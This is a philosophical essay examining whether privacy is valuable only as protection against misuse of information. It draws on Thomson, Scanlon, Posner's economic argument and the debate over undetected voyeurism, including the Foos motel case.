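# Is privacy only instrumentally valuable, and would harmless transparency be acceptable?

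## What it means to say that privacy is only instrumental

A person has informational privacy when others do not know, or cannot perceive, certain things about her, such as what she wrote in a letter or how she behaves when she thinks she is alone. Nearly everyone agrees that this privacy has some value, but philosophers and lawyers have argued since the late nineteenth century about why. One answer is that privacy is a precaution. Other people can use what they know about someone to cheat her, blackmail her or deprive her of a job, so the less they know, the safer she is. If that is the only reason privacy is valuable, then a society in which anyone could know anything about anyone, but nobody ever suffered for it, would lose nothing by lacking privacy.

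Suppose a woman leaves her diary in a coffee shop. A stranger reads it and puts it back before she returns. He will never meet her, tell anyone what he read or act on it, and she will never find out. Her job, marriage and peace of mind are unaffected. Many people will still feel that something has happened to her. If they are right, it must be something other than the harms people usually fear from a lost diary, because none of those occurred. Kevin Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, describes a similar case in which the owner returns after half an hour, finds the diary on a stranger's table and learns that the stranger never opened it. Macnish thinks the owner has lost no privacy, even though the diary was out of the owner's hands. Writers who equate privacy with control would disagree. But both sides can see that reading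 the diary differs from keeping it shut.

Since *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), "privacy" in American constitutional law has also meant the freedom to make one's own choices about matters such as contraception. This freedom, called decisional privacy, is a separate matter, because a government could watch a couple constantly without overruling any of their choices, or overrule their choices while knowing nothing about them.

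The modern debate about informational privacy goes back to *The Right to Privacy* (1890), by the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis. They complained that snapshot photography and the gossip press had invaded domestic life, and argued that the common law already contained the makings of a right "to be let alone". They gave the example of a diary entry in which a husband notes that he and his wife didn't have dinner together one evening. The courts would stop anyone from publishing the entry, even though it has no literary merit or market value. Warren and Brandeis concluded that the law protects the domestic fact rather than the piece of writing, and that the principle behind this protection is that of "an inviolate personality".

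### Means, ends and parts

A thing has instrumental value when it helps to bring about something else that is valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of aspirin, which stops or prevents pain. Some philosophers would call it instrumentally good for that reason alone, even if nothing positively good follows. A thing has final value when it is valuable for its own sake. One way to find final value is to keep asking why something is good. Helping a person in need is good because it meets the need, and meeting the need is good because it pleases her. If someone then asks why her being pleased is good, the natural reply is that it just is.

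A third possibility is constitutive value, the value a thing has as part of some larger good. The jokes that two old friends share are part of their friendship, not a cause of it in the way that aspirin is a cause of pain relief. James (2022) gives the example of the Saami, whose reindeer matter to them as part of their cultural identity and not as a means to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on value calls it a mistake to write as if everything that is good for the sake of something else must be a means to it, and gives the relation of part to whole as a likely exception.

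If something is valuable only as a means, people lose nothing by dropping it once they have an easier way to reach the same end. Someone whose headache goes away by itself has no reason to regret not taking an aspirin. A part of something cannot be replaced in this way. If two people's closeness consists partly in keeping some things between themselves, no other arrangement could give them that closeness without it. Much therefore depends on whether privacy is a means to friendship or dignity, as aspirin is a means to relieving a headache, or a part of them, as shared jokes are part of a friendship.

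Most privacy writers say "intrinsic" when they mean "final." *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 1999) distinguishes intrinsic value, which depends on a thing's internal properties, from final value, which a thing has for its own sake. A daughter may treasure her dead father's watch for its own sake, even though she values it because it was his, not for its internal properties. Privacy, too, depends on a person's relation to other people. The legal philosopher Charles Fried pointed out that it makes no sense to say that a castaway on a desert island has privacy. The strict sense of "intrinsic" therefore fits privacy badly, whether or not people have reason to value privacy for its own sake.

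Classifying particular authors is even less certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* lists the legal scholar Edward Bloustein among those who find intrinsic value in privacy. But Bloustein objected to intrusion as an affront to personal dignity, and the same passage lists dignity among the goods for which people value privacy instrumentally. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that, for Bloustein, human dignity requires privacy. This could mean that privacy helps to secure dignity as a separate good, or that being free from exposure is part of having dignity. On both readings, dignity explains why privacy is valuable. The label "intrinsic" correctly suggests that Bloustein objects to intrusion even when nobody misuses what they have seen, but that is different from claiming that privacy is valuable for its own sake.

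Warren and Brandeis appear on the same list, but they fit it even less well, since they also dwell on harm. They write that publicity can cause mental suffering far worse than a bodily injury would, and that printed gossip coarsens a whole society. Fried distrusted the move to intrinsic value altogether. He thought people make it because an instrumental defence leaves privacy looking so vulnerable, and he considered it "more a way of cutting off analysis than of carrying it forward". This is a fair warning against asserting final value without argument, but it leaves open the possibility that privacy has some.

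### Harm and wrong, loss and violation

A harm leaves a person worse off, while a wrong is a breach of what one person owes another. A mugging is both. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop is harmed but not wronged. A man who takes his neighbour's car without asking while the neighbour is on holiday, and returns it washed and with a full tank before he gets back, has wronged the neighbour but arguably left him better off.

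Privacy needs a parallel distinction between loss and violation. A loss of privacy is a change in what others know or can perceive about a person, and many losses are welcome. Macnish says that someone who shows a friend an intimate letter gives up a little privacy and gains intimacy by it. Julie Inness, whose control-based account of privacy Macnish disputes, would say instead that she has let the friend into her realm of privacy. Neither philosopher thinks anyone has misbehaved. A violation of privacy is a loss, or an attempt at one, that wrongs the person. Because attempts count, a violation doesn't require an actual loss. A peeping Tom wrongs his target even if she hides under the bed and he sees nothing of her.

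In *Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, the legal scholar Ryan Calo likewise holds that privacy harm and privacy violation can each occur without the other. He divides the harms into two categories. Objective harms occur when someone's information is used against her, as in identity theft or a leak that exposes an undercover agent. Subjective harm is the unwanted sense of being observed. The owner of the diary has suffered neither, since nobody used what was in it and she does not know that anyone looked. If the stranger violated her privacy, he did so without harming her.

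### The narrow argument

The narrow instrumental view is the claim that privacy matters only because information can be used to cause harm. Harmless transparency is a condition in which personal facts are open to others and, by stipulation, misuse of them leaves nobody worse off. Put together, they yield a short argument:

1. Privacy matters only because other people can use information about a person to harm her.
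2. In harmless transparency, nobody uses information in that way.
3. So in harmless transparency, the loss of privacy is not the loss of anything valuable.

Such a society has never existed and probably never will, but that is no objection to premise 2. A person who holds the narrow view can accept this and still campaign for the strictest data-protection law in the world, because real people do misuse what they know. The stipulation is there to test premise 1. G. E. Moore proposed a similar test for value in general, which is to imagine a thing existing in complete isolation and ask whether it would still be good. Privacy cannot exist in isolation, since it requires other people, but we can imagine that the misuse it prevents is gone and ask whether there is still any reason to want it.

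"Harm" must mean the same thing throughout the argument. If it covers every setback, including a loss of dignity or closeness, premise 1 is close to a truism, and the argument stays valid only if premise 2 excludes by stipulation the goods in dispute. The argument is interesting only if harm means the damage people do by misusing information, such as fraud, blackmail, dismissal or persecution. The plain discomfort of being watched is hard to classify. Calo compares subjective and objective privacy harm to assault and battery, where the first is the anticipation of the second, and describes the discomfort as "largely an apprehension about information-driven consequences". If so, it should fade, or at least stop being warranted, once people are sure that no consequences will follow. But "largely" leaves room for other kinds of discomfort, such as that of a man who hates being stared at on a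 train and may not be predicting anything.

The premises also don't match, because premise 1 is about what others *can* do with information and premise 2 is about what they actually do. A stranger who has read a diary and is too decent to exploit it may become less decent later. Macnish makes a related point about the bulk data that American and British intelligence agencies collected, much of which no analyst ever opened. Macnish argues that collection alone doesn't violate anyone's privacy but is still harmful, partly because it leaves people more vulnerable. To connect the premises, a defender of the argument must say either that only actual misuse matters or that misuse is impossible under harmless transparency. The first option narrows premise 1 and needs its own defence. The second requires a much stranger world than one in which people merely happen to behave well.

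### The wide view, and the question of rights

On the wide instrumental view, privacy matters only as a means, but it is a means to many goods, including autonomy and intimacy. Anyone who holds this view will reject premise 1. Fried argued that people form friendships of different depths by telling some what they do not tell others. If everybody already knew everything, there would be nothing left to confide, even if no one misused any of it. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned similarly in its 1983 ruling on a census law, arguing that people who cannot tell what those around them know about them are less free to make their own plans and decisions. This reasoning applies even if no official abuses the census returns.

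One can consistently hold that privacy is valuable only as a means and that a transparent world, however kind, would be a poor one. Something that is merely instrumental can still be indispensable, as food is for staying alive. But defenders of the wide view need evidence, because they rely on claims about what human beings need in order to form friendships or think for themselves, and such claims can turn out to be false, or true only of some societies. They must also show that nothing else would serve the same purposes. Those who consider privacy a part of friendship or dignity do not have to rule out substitutes, but they have to explain why it counts as a part, which is not obviously easier.

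The discussion so far concerns what is valuable, which is a separate question from what rights people have, since someone can have an interest without a matching right, or a right that covers something of little worth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Thomas Scanlon granted that he had an interest in not being looked at when he wished not to be, but thought that rights matching such interests would be "too broad to be part of a workable system". Warren and Brandeis held that the law protects a casual diary entry exactly as it protects the finest poem, so the right does not depend on the worth of what it covers. They also held that a publisher could not defend himself by pleading that the story was true or that he bore the subject no malice. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1975 that the right to privacy is only a cluster of other rights, over property and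 over the person, but she left open whether going unobserved is a good thing.

The narrow argument's conclusion is likewise only about value. Someone could accept every step and still hold that the stranger in the coffee shop should not have opened the diary.

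## The case that privacy has no value of its own

Judith Jarvis Thomson could agree that the stranger should not have opened the diary, and explain why without mentioning privacy. The diary belongs to the woman who left it behind, and owners have a right that other people not look inside their belongings. Thomson thought that every real violation of privacy can be explained by some other right in this way, so the right to privacy would explain nothing that other rights don't. Richard Posner argued on economic grounds that people mostly want privacy to mislead those they deal with. Both arguments make privacy look secondary, but only Posner's bears directly on premise 1, the claim that privacy matters only because other people can use information to do harm.

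### Thomson's reduction

Thomson's *The Right to Privacy* (1975), which shares its title with Warren and Brandeis's article, begins by attacking the definition of the right to privacy as the right "to be let alone". Suppose the police use an X-ray device to watch Smith through the walls of his house and an amplifier to listen to him. They can claim to have let him alone because they never touch him or go near him, yet anyone who believes in a right to privacy will think they violated his. Conversely, someone who hits Jones on the head with a brick hasn't let him alone, but hasn't invaded his privacy. Thomson thinks nobody has a very clear idea what the right to privacy is.

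Thomson then takes supposed violations one at a time and asks which right each one violates. In a case that Jeffrey Reiman quotes in *Privacy, intimacy, and personhood* (1976), someone looks at the pornographic picture you keep in your wall-safe. He violates your right that others not look at your belongings, which you have because you own them. Ownership doesn't explain what is wrong with watching Smith himself through his walls, so Thomson turns to the right over one's own person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she takes this to be a bundle of smaller, "ungrand" rights, such as the right not to be looked at. Getting a secret out of someone by torture or threats also violates rights over the person, and passing on a secret after agreeing to keep it breaks an agreement.

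Thomson defends a general right not to be looked at. It sounds absurd because people look at one another all day, but she says they usually waive it. Course notes from Pomona College explain this with her example of a man's watch. By wearing it in the street, he tacitly permits passers-by to look at it, but he has given nobody permission to look at it in his house. Likewise, a woman waives her right not to be looked at when she walks down the street, but not when she is at home behind her walls. Thomson needs this right because, without it, the right that the X-ray device violates would most obviously be a right to privacy.

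All these cases concern how someone finds a thing out. Warren and Brandeis worried more about publication, against which Thomson offers much less protection. She thinks that if a newspaper learns an embarrassing fact innocently, printing it could violate only a right not to be caused distress, and that the public's right to a free press mostly, if not always, overrides that right. She also thinks that people who gossip about you don't violate your rights if they learned the facts properly and broke no confidence. Michael Green, in Pomona College's *Thomson on privacy* (2013), is puzzled by her treatment of gossip. Thomson writes that a right against gossip would be trouble for her theory because no other right could account for it, but she had just used the right not to be caused distress to account for a possible right against publication. Green also doubts that Warren and Brandeis were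 mainly concerned with distress. One of their examples is a man who wants to keep the catalogue of his gems secret, and it is hard to see why its publication would upset him.

Thomson's "simplifying hypothesis" is that the right to privacy is a cluster of rights, each of which also belongs to some other cluster, such as the rights of owners. On her view, people have privacy rights because they have these other rights, so there is no need to find what the rights in the privacy cluster have in common.

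Thomson reduces privacy to other rights, not to harm. The man at the wall-safe violates a right even if he tells nobody and the owner never finds out. Only one right in her scheme, the right not to be caused distress, rests on harm, and there she finds almost nothing left to protect. One can therefore accept her whole paper and still say that a harmlessly transparent society would constantly violate its members' rights, unless they had waived them.

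Thomson's conclusion about rights also doesn't settle what privacy is worth. Amy Peikoff goes further than Thomson in *Beyond Reductionism* (2008). Drawing on Ayn Rand's theory of rights, she would abolish privacy as a legal concept and leave its protection to the law of property, liberty and contract. Yet she calls privacy itself "a great and legitimate value".

Peikoff also objects that a reductionist has to explain why property and liberty are fundamental and privacy is not, which she thinks Thomson took for granted. Even if every violation of privacy does break a property right or a right over the person, owners may have a right against prying eyes partly because people want privacy. The Pomona College notes defend Warren and Brandeis by comparing privacy with property. People keep their property rights over things that don't matter to them, and we do not insist on deriving those rights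 from anything else, so it is unclear why a right over private information has to be derived. Samuel Rickless, in *The Right to Privacy Unveiled* (2007), argues that Thomson's own examples point to a better, non-reductionist theory, the "Barrier Theory". They might do so because Smith and the owner of the picture have each put a wall or a safe door between the onlooker and what he wants to see.

### Scanlon and Geuss

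Thomas Scanlon replied to Thomson in the same issue of *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. He agreed that there is no single overarching right to privacy, but he denied that people have a general right not to be looked at, because such a right would be too broad to work. Pomona College's *Scanlon on privacy* quotes him as saying that the various privacy rights share a foundation in "the special interests that we have" in being free from certain intrusions. Conventions protect these interests by marking out zones, which can be places, such as the home, or circumstances in which certain questions are improper. Inside a zone, people can stop watching for observers. Scanlon thought conventions could set the boundaries in many different ways, so long as people understand and respect "some system of limits to observation".

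Such zones can matter even where ownership seems irrelevant. Suppose someone spies on a borrowed picture that a man keeps in his hotel room. The man owns neither the picture nor the room, but the spy seems to wrong him just as he would wrong an owner. Thomson could answer that the man has paid to use the room and may use the picture, and that these lesser property rights are enough to explain the wrong. But a man who rents a market stall has also paid to use a space, and passers-by do not wrong him by looking in. To explain the difference, we have to mention what people do in bedrooms and why they would rather do it unobserved, which means using privacy to explain the property right.

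Someone who believes premise 1 can accept all of this, since people may want zones free from observation only because observers can be dangerous. In his reply, Scanlon makes privacy a reason for the rights again, but he doesn't specify the special interests. James Rachels started from Scanlon's question in *Why privacy is important* (1975), the third paper in the exchange, and answered that there are several such interests and no single simple explanation. In *What Is the Right to Privacy?* (2014), Andrei Marmor proposed just one, an interest in having a reasonable measure of control over how we present ourselves to others. He thinks this requires a fairly predictable environment, in which people can tell where information about them is likely to go.

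In a 2001 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Raymond Geuss agrees with Thomson that the right to privacy picks out no single property or interest. He adds that the things people group under "privacy" are "disparate goods". Many are extremely important, but the reasons for promoting one have little to do with those for promoting another.

This is a claim about value, so it comes closer to premise 1 than anything in Thomson, but it does not support that premise. If the goods are as different as Geuss thinks, it would be surprising if they all mattered only as protection against misuse. His view is equally a problem for the claim that privacy as such has final value, because privacy may not be a single thing. Whether privacy has final value may need to be answered separately for a secret ballot and a locked bathroom door.

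### The economic argument

Posner, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, set out his view in a University of Georgia lecture published as *The Right of Privacy* (1978). The lecture was part of a joint project with the economist George Stigler. He published a shorter version, *An Economic Theory of Privacy*, the same year.

Posner begins with two goods, privacy and prying. People will go to some expense to conceal facts about themselves and to discover facts about others. He thinks most prying is sensible because we need to know whom we are dealing with. An employer wants to know whether a worker is seriously ill, and a woman wants to know whether her fiancé is sterile. A worker or fiancé who hides such a fact may get an agreement that the other party would have refused. We don't allow a merchant to misdescribe his goods. Posner points out that people "sell" themselves too, and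 he sees no reason why the law should help them misrepresent themselves when they do.

Posner would protect secrets where secrecy encourages people to produce something useful. A shrewd buyer who has spent money finding out what a thing is worth would stop doing so if he had to tell the seller. A homeowner, by contrast, learns about his leaking roof by living under it, so making him tell a buyer discourages no useful research. Posner would also protect conversations. If A runs down C while talking to B, and C has a right to listen, A will choose his words with more care. Once everyone has adjusted, talk is stiffer and C learns little from listening. Posner therefore concludes that the law should protect business secrets and confine eavesdropping to the discovery of illegal activities, but should give people no general right to conceal their ill health, bad temper or income. He objected to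 the American law that stopped credit bureaus from reporting bankruptcies more than fourteen years old and other adverse information more than seven years old.

An invented example shows who gains and who pays when a fact stays hidden. Of 100 drivers, 80 are careful and 20 are risky. Each year a careful driver has a 2 per cent chance of an accident and a risky driver has a 12 per cent chance. An accident costs $10,000, so their expected claims are $200 and $1,200. Assume that insurers compete until they charge exactly what they expect to pay out.

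Suppose 80 of 100 drivers are careful, with expected claims of $200 each, and 20 are risky, with expected claims of $1,200 each. If insurers can see driving records, they charge each driver his own expected claims. If the records are private, they must charge everyone the same, and the price that covers the claims is (80 × $200 + 20 × $1,200) ÷ 100 = $400. Each risky driver then saves $800 and each careful driver pays $200 more. The savings and the extra payments each total $16,000, so privacy transfers money from careful drivers to risky ones without changing the total paid.

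That holds if the law makes everyone buy insurance. Suppose instead that insurance is voluntary and that a careful driver will pay no more than $300 for it. At $400, all 80 careful drivers leave. The insurers now have only risky customers and must charge them $1,200, which is what those drivers would have paid if their records had been open. Nobody gains, and the careful drivers each lose cover that was worth $100 more to them than it cost to provide, a total loss of $8,000.

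| | Careful driver pays | Risky driver pays |
|---|---|---|
| Records open | $200 | $1,200 |
| Records private, insurance compulsory | $400 | $400 |
| Records private, insurance voluntary | Goes uninsured | $1,200 |

Private records also weaken the incentive to improve, even when everyone has to insure. Suppose $300 of lessons would make a risky driver careful. He would save $1,000 a year if records were open, but if they were private his improvement would lower everybody's premium by $10, so he probably wouldn't bother.

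The numbers do not show that the transfer in the second row is unjust. If the higher risk came from an inherited illness and not from bad driving, many people would want the healthy to share the cost. But hiding a fact can be a poor way to help, because it may harm other people who are also badly off. Pomona College (2018) course notes quote a study of what happens when employers cannot see applicants' criminal records. Its estimates include a fall in employment of 2.3 percentage points for young, low-skilled Hispanic men. The study's author concluded that employers who can't see a record discriminate against groups that contain more ex-offenders. Applicants from those groups who have never committed a crime then lose job opportunities because other applicants' records are hidden.

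### What the economic argument assumes

So concealment can leave other people worse off. But Premise 1 requires that nobody has any interest in concealment beyond the advantage it gives them or the harm it spares them. Posner does not try to prove this. He says that one could treat privacy as something people simply like, as they like turnips or beer, but that economists cannot analyse tastes, so the analysis would come to "a grinding halt". He therefore assumes that people want privacy only as a means, and leaves the reader to decide whether this captures enough of reality. Because this is an assumption, nobody can cite his conclusions as evidence for it. As the Pomona College notes on his article point out, the article does not strictly conflict with any claim about privacy's ultimate value.

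As evidence, Posner observes that people sitting next to a stranger on an aeroplane often enjoy talking about themselves, and grow reticent only with friends, relatives and colleagues, who might use what they hear. He concludes that reticence is "generally a means rather than an end". This is a good observation, and it counts against the view that people always want privacy for its own sake. But the passenger chooses what to tell. She might feel quite differently if the stranger had read her diary while she slept, even if he were no more able to use it against her.

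His other example is income. He suggests that people with low incomes hide them to get credit, and that people with high incomes hide them from thieves, tax collectors and needy relatives. These motives could explain the secrecy, but he does not show that they explain all of it. Experiments would have to test whether people still conceal things when they would lose nothing by disclosing them.

Nudity does not fit the assumption well. Posner grants that most people dislike being seen naked "quite apart from any discreditable fact" that might come to light. He supports a right to this kind of privacy because it does others little harm. The Pomona College notes give the example of what someone looks like in the shower. Keeping this secret gives him no advantage in a bargain, and anyone who really wants to know can make him an offer. These arguments explain why granting the right does little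 harm, but not why people want it.

Even Posner's defence of private conversation goes beyond premise 1. Suppose C is forgiving and would never retaliate against A. If A is at all kind, he will still guard his words when C can hear them, to avoid hurting C's feelings. A and B lose their frank conversation although nobody has misused anything. Posner's defence therefore gives a reason for the wide instrumental view.

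Posner also moves too quickly from selective disclosure to deception. He sees an attempt to manipulate others where Marmor sees a legitimate interest in self-presentation. Selective disclosure is sometimes manipulative, but a teacher who doesn't tell her pupils about her divorce is not pretending to be married, and pupils who found out would have no grounds to complain that she had cheated them.

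### What a defender of final value must supply

In a letter to the magazine *Regulation*, published as *The Humanism of Privacy*, one reader wrote that Posner's article unfairly played down human needs and that the protection of personal privacy is a critical individual right. The reader may well be right, but that claim gives someone who accepts Posner's assumption no reason to abandon it. Fried, who wanted defenders of privacy to say what it was for, warned in 1970 that talk of intrinsic value can cut analysis short, and his warning applies to replies like this one.

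Someone who says that privacy is good for its own sake can't answer that demand directly, since on this view privacy need not serve any further purpose. But she can still give reasons for her view. She needs a case in which privacy brings none of its usual benefits and people still have reason to want it. She also needs a reason to trust our reactions to the case. People who have spent their lives guarding against misuse may still feel uneasy after a philosopher assures them that there is none, as someone afraid of heights feels uneasy behind thick glass.

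A defender of privacy's intrinsic value must also say what exactly is good about it. The mere fact that others do not know things about a person is unlikely to be the answer, because a woman who shows a friend an intimate letter gives up some of that and usually has nothing to regret. The defender might reply that the loss is real but small, and that the gain in closeness outweighs it. Or she might say that the value lies in being able to choose who reads the letter. That is more plausible, but it makes control valuable rather than being unknown, and she would then have to show that control is worth having even when nobody would take advantage of a person who lacked it.

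If she explains the value of privacy by appeal to dignity, she may show that it has constitutive value, as a part of dignity, rather than final value. That would still be enough to reject premise 1.

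## Secret watching that is never discovered

Philosophers who want a case where privacy brings none of its usual benefits often imagine a voyeur nobody catches. He watches a woman undress through a gap in her curtains. She never finds out, he tells no one, and he makes no use of what he saw. Tony Doyle (2009), in *Privacy and perfect voyeurism*, uses "perfect voyeurism" to mean any secret watching or listening that nobody discovers or publicises.

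Stuart Green (2018), in *To See and Be Seen*, a study of the criminal law on voyeurism and indecent exposure, describes the case more strictly. His voyeur keeps no record, and the watching makes him no more likely to commit other sexual offences. The neighbours don't know about him either, so they don't lower their blinds or distrust one another. The watching is also less likely to do harm if he is a stranger. Miriam Solomon (2010), answering a question on the website AskPhilosophers about a man who had spied on his roommate, thought he had probably damaged their relationship even if she never found out, because secrets get in the way of friendship. Green suspects that harmless voyeurism is quite common, though nobody has counted the cases, since they go undiscovered.

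### The motel owner

The best-known real case nearly fits this description. Gerald Foos owned a motel in Aurora, Colorado, and spied on his guests. Maclean's, in *Gay Talese on the creepiest motel in America*, describes ceiling slots, six inches by fourteen, that guests probably took for ventilation. Foos watched in silence from a few feet overhead, took detailed notes and regarded himself as a sex researcher. In 1980 the journalist Gay Talese accepted his invitation to join him on the viewing platform, and in 2016 Talese published the story as *The Voyeur's Motel*. According to the philosopher David Boonin (2017), Foos repeatedly insisted that his watching was "harmless" because his "guests were unaware of it".

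Foos is an unreliable witness. Julie Wheelwright recounts in *The Orgy Next Door* (2017) that he claimed to have owned the motel from 1965 to 1995, but that the *Washington Post* found he had sold it in 1980 and bought it back eight years later. A murder he recorded in his journal closely resembled an unsolved killing at a Denver hotel. Talese told the newspaper he should not have believed a word Foos said, then announced that he was not disavowing the book. Talese had used the platform himself, so there is little doubt that Foos spied on people, but the journals are poor evidence of what Foos saw.

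Foos also failed to keep his secret. His wife and Talese knew, and he sent Talese hundreds of pages of notes. For years he would not let Talese name him, and his book's publisher, Grove Atlantic, remarks that he was preserving for himself the privacy he denied his guests. Stuart Green suspects that surviving guests who read the story decades later suffered intense distress. So Foos's claim that his watching was harmless was at best a prediction. Two guests could have stayed in the same week of 1975, one of whom died in 2010 knowing nothing, while the other recognised the motel in a magazine in 2016. Foos would have done the same thing to both, but if only harm can make voyeurism wrong, and harm requires that the victim find out, he wronged only the second.

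### Doyle's defence of the perfect voyeur

Doyle argues that there is nothing wrong with perfect voyeurism. He is not soft on voyeurs in general, since he thinks that detected or publicised voyeurism can do grave harm and to that extent deserves severe punishment. A view like his needs an argument along these lines:

1. An act wrongs a person only if it harms her.
2. Perfect voyeurism does not harm the person watched.
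3. So perfect voyeurism does not wrong her.

According to this argument, the woman does lose privacy, because the voyeur now knows what she looks like undressed, but this loss is not a violation.

Doyle considers arguments by Stanley Benn, Daniel Nathan and James Moor that the act is wrong, and concludes that all three fail. Benn's argument appeals to respect for persons, which is the subject of the next section. Stuart Green cites Nathan's paper *Just Looking* (1990) to support a different claim, that a voyeur who uses a woman's nudity for his own gratification, without her consent, infringes her sexual autonomy. Someone on Doyle's side can ask what the infringement consists of. The woman still chooses when and with whom she goes to bed, and the man at the window overrules none of her decisions. He does deprive her of a say in who sees her. But if that is all "infringing her autonomy" means,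 the phrase only restates that he watched without permission, and a defender of the first premise can still ask why this matters when no harm follows.

One could also object that the woman was not secure, because she was at the mercy of a man who might have done something worse. That is a good objection to real voyeurs. But the perfect voyeur would not have done anything worse, so the objection applies to him only if being at someone's mercy is bad even when that person is certain to do nothing more.

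Doyle's leniency towards undetected voyeurs is hard to reconcile with his severity towards detected ones. Barry Freundel, a rabbi in Washington, secretly filmed women as they undressed for a ritual bath, and pleaded guilty in 2015 to fifty-two counts of voyeurism. Green reports that eighteen of the women testified at his sentencing. One told the court that Freundel had lectured them about the evils of pornography while turning them into his own "porn stars". She was complaining about what he did without her knowledge. If filming her was innocent until somebody found out, she was mistaken, and part of the grave harm of detection comes from victims misunderstanding what happened to them.

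Doyle could reply that people can be distressed without believing that anyone did wrong. A man whose colleague accidentally opens the bathroom door on him is mortified but blames nobody. This explains embarrassment but not the women's anger. Some of that anger was no doubt because Freundel, unlike a stranger at a window, betrayed the trust placed in him as a rabbi, but probably not all of it.

### Whether she is harmed after all

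Boonin disputes the second premise. He thinks Foos relied on the adage that what you don't know can't hurt you. In his view, the adage is wrong about harm, so undiscovered voyeurism is not the harmless vice it appears to be. Whether he is right depends on what it takes to harm someone.

On the simplest theory, harm is bad experience, or whatever leads to it. On this theory, a secret embezzler harms his employer, because the employer will eventually have less money to enjoy, but the perfect voyeur harms no one, because the woman's experience never changes.

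Calo counts only unwelcome feelings of being observed and adverse uses of information as privacy harms, so on his theory too, a peeping Tom who is never discovered and never misuses what he sees causes no privacy harm. Calo also accepts that a man who hallucinates that someone is watching him suffers a privacy harm although nobody has violated his privacy, just as a falling branch can injure a person without anyone having done wrong. By the same reasoning, the hidden peeping Tom can do wrong without causing a privacy harm.

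The standard objection to the experience theory concerns betrayal. Lowry Pressly, in an essay for *The Point*, observes that people who discover a betrayal are hurt because they were betrayed, not because they found out. If the feeling were the only bad thing, he adds, victims would feel violated because they feel violated, which is circular. He concludes that the violation itself is the harm. But the observation supports equally well the weaker conclusion that the victims were wronged, whether or not they were harmed. People can be angry about being wronged even when they are no worse off, as the neighbour whose car came back washed and full of petrol may be.

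On other theories, a person is harmed when something she wants for her own life fails to happen, even if she never learns of it. A motel guest presumably wanted nobody to watch her, so Foos harmed her as soon as he looked. These theories are limited to desires about her own life because of cases like one of Derek Parfit's, in which a woman meets a sick stranger and hopes he will recover. If he dies years later without her knowing, her hope has been disappointed, but her life has not gone any worse. The guest's wish that nobody watch her in bed clearly does concern her own life.

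Her reason for the wish also matters. Suppose a man wants to keep his bank details secret purely to protect his money, and a clerk reads them and forgets them. The man's wish was frustrated, but his money is safe, and it is hard to say what he has lost. If motel guests want to be unobserved only to prevent gossip and blackmail, as Posner's assumption about privacy would imply, Foos did them no harm until he started talking. On the preference theory, perfect voyeurism is harmful only if people want privacy at least partly for its own sake. The theory does not establish whether they do. Some guests may also have had no wish to be unobserved. A guest who would have been amused to learn about the platform was not harmed, though Foos had no way of telling her from the others.

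Many philosophers prefer a comparative test, on which an act harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Here, we compare the woman's life with the one she would have had if the voyeur had stayed at home. She has the same friends, work and thoughts in both, and the only difference is that a man looked at her one evening. To decide whether that difference leaves her worse off, we also need a view about what makes a life go well.

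James Edwards, in *Harm Principles*, treats harm as whatever diminishes a person's prospects in life, which depend partly on her ability to pursue the valuable projects and goals she has set herself. On this view, someone who never discovers that she was watched has not been harmed. Stuart Green, who thinks of harm as a setback to interests, also concludes that pure voyeurism is wrong but harmless. Someone who believes that privacy in itself makes a life better will say that she is slightly worse off, but that assumes what is in dispute.

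The comparative test also gives a strange result if the voyeur does some good. Suppose that on his tenth visit he sees the woman collapse, anonymously calls an ambulance, and saves her life. She is much better off than if he had never come. She could be glad he called and still object to the other nine visits, so her objection can't be that the watching left her worse off overall.

### Pressly on what the victim loses

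Pressly tries to explain what you lose when someone secretly watches you. He imagines a bored hacker on the other side of the world who sees every search and every bad draft on your computer but never does anything with them. Suppose you are ashamed of your interest in graffiti. Nobody you know ever hears about it, so you can pretend to oppose graffiti all your life and keep your reputation. Pressly thinks the hacker has still taken something from you.

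Pressly starts from the claim that a person's self is partly made up of how other people see her. So as long as nobody has seen certain things about her, what she is like stays somewhat open, both to others and to herself. Once the hacker has read your searches, she can never see you as someone who was not interested in graffiti. She has fixed one version of you, and you cannot correct it because you don't know it exists. The interest in self-presentation that Marmor describes is closely related, but Pressly thinks the loss remains even when your efforts to present yourself succeed completely.

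If this is right, premise 1 of the narrow argument is false. The hacker does damage by knowing, and would do so even if she could not misuse what she knows. But this loss is probably not what people object to, and it is probably small, since you lose only the possibility of appearing differently to someone you will never meet. Pressly is unsure whether the harm lasts after the person who knows has forgotten or died.

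The account also covers too much. A passer-by who sees you through a café window with a book about graffiti fixes a version of you as firmly as a spy does, yet nobody thinks he has violated your privacy. Pressly first says the lack of permission is not the issue, but by the end of the essay he wonders whether being known can be separated from permission at all. The café example suggests that it can't, at least if the account is meant to explain what is wrong with spying.

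In other cases there is no possibility left to lose. Green describes a woman whose lover or doctor secretly looks through her window while she undresses. He already knows exactly what she looks like and learns nothing new, yet he has plainly invaded her privacy. We can decide that he shouldn't have looked without first establishing that she looked different to him when she thought she was alone, a possibility Pressly could raise. The case is also awkward for the narrow view, because it is hard to describe the objection to his looking as a fear about information when he gained none.

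### Reducing the risk to zero

None of the three theories of harm gives the woman a secure basis for complaint, so Doyle's second premise is fairly plausible. Most people will still feel that the voyeur did something wrong. The obvious explanation that keeps the first premise is that real voyeurs risk discovery, and we condemn the perfect one because we can't stop thinking about that risk.

To test this, suppose that the woman would lose 1,000 units of well-being if the watching were discovered, and that the man gains 1 unit of pleasure from watching her.

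| Chance of discovery | Expected cost to her | His pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 |

In the top row the watching is clearly bad. In the middle row the expected harm and the pleasure cancel out, and in the bottom row a crude utilitarian would have to say the watching makes the world slightly better. Our disapproval doesn't seem to shrink to match, as it should if we cared only about risk. A man who spends a month learning to drill through a ceiling silently has greatly reduced the risk, but few people would think better of him for it.

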